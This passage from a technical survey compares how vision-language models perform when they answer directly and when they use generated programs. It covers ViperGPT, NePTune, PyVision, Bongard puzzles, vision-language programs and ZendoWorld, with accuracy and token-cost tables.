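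Code scored higher than plain language on OK-VQA (53.8% against 45.1%) and tied with it on GQA. Plain language scored higher on two multiple-choice benchmarks, A-OKVQA (63.0% against 58.9%) and ScienceQA (64.6% against 47.7%).

The ScienceQA gap probably reflects which model supplies the knowledge. For example, one free-form question is about which country the maker of a device comes from. In both methods, BLIP-2 identified the company as Nintendo. The program then queried BLIP-2 for Nintendo's home country, while in Successive Prompting the language model answered "Japan" itself. Both answers were correct, but a language model is likely to be better than BLIP-2 at school science. Crashes may also have lowered the programs' scores. With all its functions available, ViperGPT failed to finish on 21% of the ScienceQA questions, compared with 4% or fewer on the free-form sets.

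Extra steps can also lower accuracy. Amjith (2026), in *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, trained the small VLM Qwen2.5-VL-3B to ask and answer its own sub-questions. The training rewarded a right answer only if the response included at least one sub-question. On A-OKVQA, the trained model scored 52.2%, compared with 51.6% after the same training without sub-questions, a difference of three questions out of 500. On CLEVR, it scored 97.6% when asked directly and 81.0% when it had to write sub-questions first.

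Even before this training, the 3B model scored 97.4% on CLEVR. Amjith graded leniently, accepting any response that contained the right answer. Even so, a program can add very little on CLEVR's ordinary questions.

### NePTune with and without its program

Kamali and Kordjamshidi ran NePTune on 2,000 CLEVR questions with three backbones. Each cell gives the backbone's percentage accuracy when it answers directly, then when it is used inside NePTune. The number of questions in each category can be calculated from the published percentages.

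| Type of question | Questions | InternVL2.5-8B | Ovis1.6-9B | Qwen2VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does such an object exist? | 279 | 87.1 → 93.2 | 86.7 → 88.5 | 98.2 → 84.6 |
| What is its colour, shape, size or material? | 690 | 98.3 → 96.8 | 90.1 → 96.2 | 93.8 → 91.3 |
| Do two objects share an attribute? | 360 | 98.6 → 91.9 | 90.3 → 88.3 | 99.4 → 78.3 |
| How many are there? | 496 | 74.6 → 87.1 | 75.4 → 78.8 | 87.5 → 70.2 |
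| Which group is larger? | 175 | 90.9 → 92.6 | 78.3 → 89.1 | 90.3 → 88.6 |
| All | 2,000 | 90.3 → 92.7 | 85.0 → 88.8 | 93.6 → 82.6 |

With the program, InternVL2.5 answered 62 more counting questions correctly and 24 fewer attribute comparisons. Including smaller changes on other question types, the net gain was 48 correct answers, or 2.4 points.

Qwen2VL lost 220 correct answers. Kamali and Kordjamshidi mainly blame attribute comparisons, where accuracy fell by 21 points. But more of the lost answers were to counting questions (86, compared with 76 for attribute comparisons), because CLEVR has more of them. Another 38 were to questions about existence.

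These losses fit Qwen2VL's weakness at individual judgements, which affects colours as well as "same size". Its F1 scores for red, blue, green and cyan were between 0.80 and 0.84. A program that counts red objects has to judge every object's colour, so each mistake can change the total. When asked directly, Qwen2VL evidently gets many answers right without depending on these separate judgements, possibly because it was trained on CLEVR or similar pictures.

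A program helped when the model it called was better at making single judgements about an image than at combining them. It lowered accuracy when the model already combined judgements well and the program forced it to rely on its weaker single judgements. The gains were small on questions written by people. On CLEVR-Humans, InternVL2.5 scored 85.95% alone and 87.67% inside NePTune.

### Reasoning about an object, or drawing its box

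NePTune's largest gains were on other tests. The table again shows accuracy without and with the program.

| Test | InternVL2.5-8B | Ovis1.6-9B | Qwen2VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ref-GTA | 7.0 → 69.7 | 2.8 → 56.3 | 1.8 → 68.9 |
| CLEVR-Ref | 27 → 91 | 4 → 75 | 21 → 71 |
| CLEVR-RPM | 47 → 80 | 49 → 80 | 53 → 71 |

On Ref-GTA and CLEVR-Ref, the VLM has to write a box's coordinates when used alone, but in NePTune it only judges the detector's boxes. The VLM alone could therefore score low because it picked the wrong object, or because it picked the right one and placed the box badly.

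Ovis1.6 answers 85% of ordinary CLEVR questions correctly, many of which require picking out an object by its relation to others. But it gets only 4% of the boxes right on CLEVR-Ref, which uses the same kind of pictures, so most of its errors there are probably in writing coordinates.

On Ref-GTA, the cause is harder to determine. InternVL2.5 can write usable coordinates for photographs, since it gets 76% of the boxes right on Ref-Adv, but something about the video-game images stops it from doing the same. The task doesn't seem to require a program, since the detector Florence-2 scored 58.65% without one. Using a program isn't enough to do well either, because ViperGPT uses one and scored 1.4%.

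A cleaner test would be to number the detector's boxes on the image and ask the VLM for the number of the correct box. Kamali and Kordjamshidi don't report such a test, so the rise from 7% to 70% measures the combined effect of the detector, the separate judgements and the program.

Across six tests, NePTune raised InternVL2.5's accuracy by 28.7 points on average, but nearly three quarters of that gain came from Ref-GTA and CLEVR-Ref, where a VLM answering directly has to write coordinates. CLEVR-RPM gives better evidence that the program helps with reasoning, because its answers are yes or no. All three VLMs scored about the same as guessing when asked directly, and between 71% and 80% inside NePTune.

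### Code written after looking at the picture

ViperGPT and NePTune follow the scheme z = π(q), in which the generator never receives the image. Since 2025, more systems have let the VLM itself write the code, look at the result and write more:

z₁ = π(q, x),  r₁ = φ(x, z₁)

z₂ = π(q, x, z₁, r₁),  r₂ = φ(x, z₂)

and so on, until the model states an answer based on everything so far. The image x now appears inside π, so the code can depend on what the model sees.

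In the loop that *PyVision* describes, the system loads the image into Python as a variable. The model's code can print text or display a new picture, and the system adds the output to the model's context. Variables persist between turns, so later code can enhance a crop that earlier code made. Each piece of code runs in a separate process, which keeps a crash from ending the session.

Asked what kind of business a tiny board in a street scene advertises, the model cropped the picture and adjusted the crop over three turns until it could read "YOGA". A ViperGPT program would have had nothing to crop if its detector had missed the board. On V\*, a test of small details in large photographs, more than 83% of the operations PyVision's models wrote were crops.

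The loop raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on V\* by 7.8 points, or about 15 more correct answers on the 191 questions. On a set of simple geometric puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 79.2%. These puzzles suit code especially well because it can measure clean lines and shapes exactly.

### Training small models to use tools

Smaller models have to learn to use the loop, and reinforcement learning can teach them to abandon it. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PyVision-RL*, call this interaction collapse. As training goes on, the model calls its tools less and less often. To prevent this, they add a bonus for each tool call, but only if the answer is right:

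R = 1 + 0.1n for a right answer after n tool calls, and R = 0 for a wrong answer.

A right answer earns a reward of 1.0 with no tool calls and 1.5 with five. This can penalise good short solutions, because training compares several attempts at the same question. If one attempt succeeds with one call and another with five, their rewards are 1.1 and 1.5, and the shorter one falls below the average. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by training on the questions whose attempts have the most varied rewards. Even so, frequent tool calls after such training are poor evidence that the calls were useful.

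The table compares models that all start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on V\*, on TIR-Bench and on WeMath, which tests mathematics with pictures.

| Model | Tools | V\* | WeMath | TIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 78.5 | 34.6 | 16.0 |
| DeepEyes | Fixed tools for cropping and zooming | 85.6 | 38.9 | 17.3 |
| DeepEyes-v2 | Python | 81.8 | 38.1 | – |
| PyVision-Image | Python | 88.7 | 47.7 | 19.8 |

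DeepEyes did better on V\* with its fixed tools than DeepEyes-v2 did with Python. An ordinary zoom may be all the model needs to find small details. The gains over Qwen2.5-VL-7B also include the effect of additional training, so the table doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

For a stronger model, the gain depends heavily on the task. In the VisualCoding tests of October 2026, vision tools and code raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 14 points on TIR-Bench but barely raised it on PuzzleVQA's abstract patterns, which the model already handled well without them.

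### When the model has the last word

The loop lacks several advantages of the older scheme. ViperGPT's answer is the value its program returns, so anyone who runs the program with the same vision models should get the same answer. In *PyVision*, the model writes the answer after reading the code's output, so the answer need not follow from the code.

For example, one puzzle involves counting the nested squares in a picture. The code found ten contours. The model then reasoned in words that each square has an inner and an outer edge, so there are five squares. This answer was right, and the model ran more code to check it, but no program performed the step from ten to five. In another example, the code took the right approach, which was to subtract two pictures pixel by pixel, but the model still listed some of the differences wrongly.

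In VisualCoding's tests, an agent with the final say changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The reward Zhao and colleagues use in training doesn't address this problem, because it depends on whether the answer is right and how many calls came before it, not on whether the answer agrees with the output.

Code that crops an image at fixed pixel coordinates is harder to reuse because the coordinates are useful for only one image. ViperGPT's program for dividing muffins among children, by contrast, works on any picture that shows both.

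### Finding a rule from example pictures

All these tests supply the question. In another kind of test, the system has to find a hidden rule from pictures that follow it and pictures that don't. A program helps here because the system can run a candidate rule on every example and reject it if it fails.

#### Bongard problems

*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) uses a classic set of puzzles from 1970. Each puzzle has six drawings that share a property and six that lack it, for example six with smooth outlines and six with jagged ones.

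In the first test, the VLM received the correct rule and ten labelled drawings, and classified the remaining two either by reasoning in words or by writing programs. A program for "elongated" needs a numerical threshold, which is difficult to guess. The VLM therefore left the threshold open and suggested a range, and an optimiser tried values within it. The combined system used the programs if they classified at least 90% of the labelled drawings correctly, and otherwise reasoned in words.

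The table shows the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in percent.

| Method | All | Concepts | Number | Sameness | Size | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 83.5 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 84.5 | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| Programs | 82.1 | 85.8 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 93.1 | 79.2 |
| Both | 86.5 | 91.9 | 83.3 | 89.3 | 95.8 | 81.5 |

Programs did better than answers in words on spatial relations and on judging whether shapes were the same, but much worse on number problems, even though counting is easy in code. Many of these drawings have to be divided into parts before anything can be counted, and each drawing divides differently. With GPT-4o, which is weaker at programming, programs scored almost five points lower overall than answers in words.

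In the second test, the system had to find the rule itself. Claude alone solved 44 of 99 problems, the combined system solved 51, and people solved 47 on average. The combined system could choose among 12 candidate rules, so some of the improvement may come from having more attempts.

Langenfeld and colleagues point out that if a program classifies the drawings, a person can also read the rule it uses. A VLM that classifies them directly may state one rule in words but use something else.

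#### Vision-language programs

In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues use a vision-language model (VLM) only to describe the pictures, and let a search algorithm choose the rule for classifying them. The VLM first suggests words for objects, properties and actions, then describes each picture with them. The algorithm spends up to ten seconds combining the words with operations such as "and", "not" and counting. It picks the rule that classifies the most examples correctly, and breaks ties by choosing the one with the higher weight.

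A word's weight is

w = (p / P) × p / (p + n),

where p of the P positive pictures contain it and n negative pictures do. Suppose "candles" fits all six positive pictures and one negative one. Its weight is 1 × 6/7 ≈ 0.86. If "birthday cake" fits all six and a different negative picture, its weight is the same. Neither word alone separates the pictures, but "candles and birthday cake" does. In a similar example, the VLM on its own proposed just "candles", although one of the negative pictures contained some.

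Across five test sets, this method raised the average accuracy of five VLMs by 5.5 to 13.5 points. Much of the gain came from CLEVR-Hans3, which uses CLEVR-style scenes. On that set, the VLMs scored no better than guessing without programs, and 66% to 86% with them. On the other four sets, the average gain for four of the five VLMs was only two or three points, and some scores fell. CLEVR-Hans3 contains only three rules, so it is a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

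The programs made errors easier to repair. When Wüst and colleagues examined the rules Qwen3-VL had produced for CLEVR-Hans3, they found that some wrongly depended on the colours red and gold. Removing those two words raised accuracy by 13.3 points. A person had to find the mistake and know that the colours were irrelevant, but the correction needed no retraining.

#### ZendoWorld

*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) describes a harder game, in which the system also chooses its own examples. The system starts with two pictures of coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids, and one picture follows a hidden rule. It then proposes new scenes and learns whether each one follows the rule. It wins if it states an equivalent rule after seeing at most 30 examples.

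The table compares a VLM that does everything in words with an extended version of the vision-language programs. In the last two columns, the systems received exact written descriptions of the scenes instead of pictures. The figures are percentages of games won over 28 rules and five runs.

| VLM | Words, pictures | Programs, pictures | Words, descriptions | Programs, descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
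| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33.6 | 35.7 | 58.6 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.7 | 17.9 | 43.6 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.9 | 10.7 | 33.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.6 | 11.4 | 2.1 | 49.3 |

With pictures, programs gave no clear advantage over answering directly in words. With exact descriptions, programs won about half of the games whichever model was used, while direct answers won between 2% and 59%. The program search made up for weak reasoning but not for weak perception. The strongest model did slightly better answering in words, although the GPT models ran at a low reasoning setting and might have done even better at a higher one.

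A system with a vision network trained on these scenes and a rule language designed for the game won 92.1% of the games it played from pictures. People won 73.3% of the six games they tried.

The choice of operations in the rule language also mattered. In a larger test with Gemma and Qwen, program search won every game whose rule depended only on whether the number of pieces was even or odd, while the VLMs working in words won none. The program language has a built-in parity operation, so the search finds such a rule quickly. Neither approach solved any rule that joined two conditions with "and" or "or".

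### Tokens, time and failures

A model that uses a program can avoid writing long chains of reasoning. Wüst and colleagues compared their programs with versions of the same models that reason at length before answering. The table shows accuracy in percent and the number of tokens used on each test set.

| Model and method | COCOLogic | Tokens | CLEVR-Hans3 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, long reasoning | 78.5 | 115,813 | 65.0 | 98,046 |
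| GPT-5, programs without reasoning | 81.8 | 17,404 | 68.3 | 8,058 |
| GPT-5, programs with short reasoning | 84.3 | 183,387 | 70.0 | 84,642 |
| Qwen3-VL, long reasoning | 81.8 | 108,346 | 46.7 | 106,922 |
| Qwen3-VL, programs without reasoning | 78.8 | 22,341 | 68.3 | 5,052 |

For GPT-5, the differences in accuracy are too small to mean much, because each method ran once on ten rules from COCOLogic and three from CLEVR-Hans3. The difference in token use is much clearer. Without reasoning, the programs used 5 to 21 times fewer tokens. This comparison leaves out the computing time for the search and doesn't account for formatting failures. With another VLM, Kimi-VL, about 13% of the scene descriptions for COCOLogic were malformed.

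In *Playing ZendoWorld*, games took far longer with program search than in words. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a game took about 8 minutes in words and 2 hours 17 minutes with program search, including time spent waiting for the model. Program search also used about twice as many tokens. With GPT-5 mini, program search used slightly fewer tokens than words but took three times as long.

Code can also reduce the amount of visual input. For questions about videos, Zhao and colleagues load the video only into Python and let the model choose which frames to view. Their model used about 5,000 visual tokens per question, compared with 45,000 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which samples frames at regular intervals. Their model was also more accurate (44.0% versus about 37%), though it had received extra training on spatial questions.
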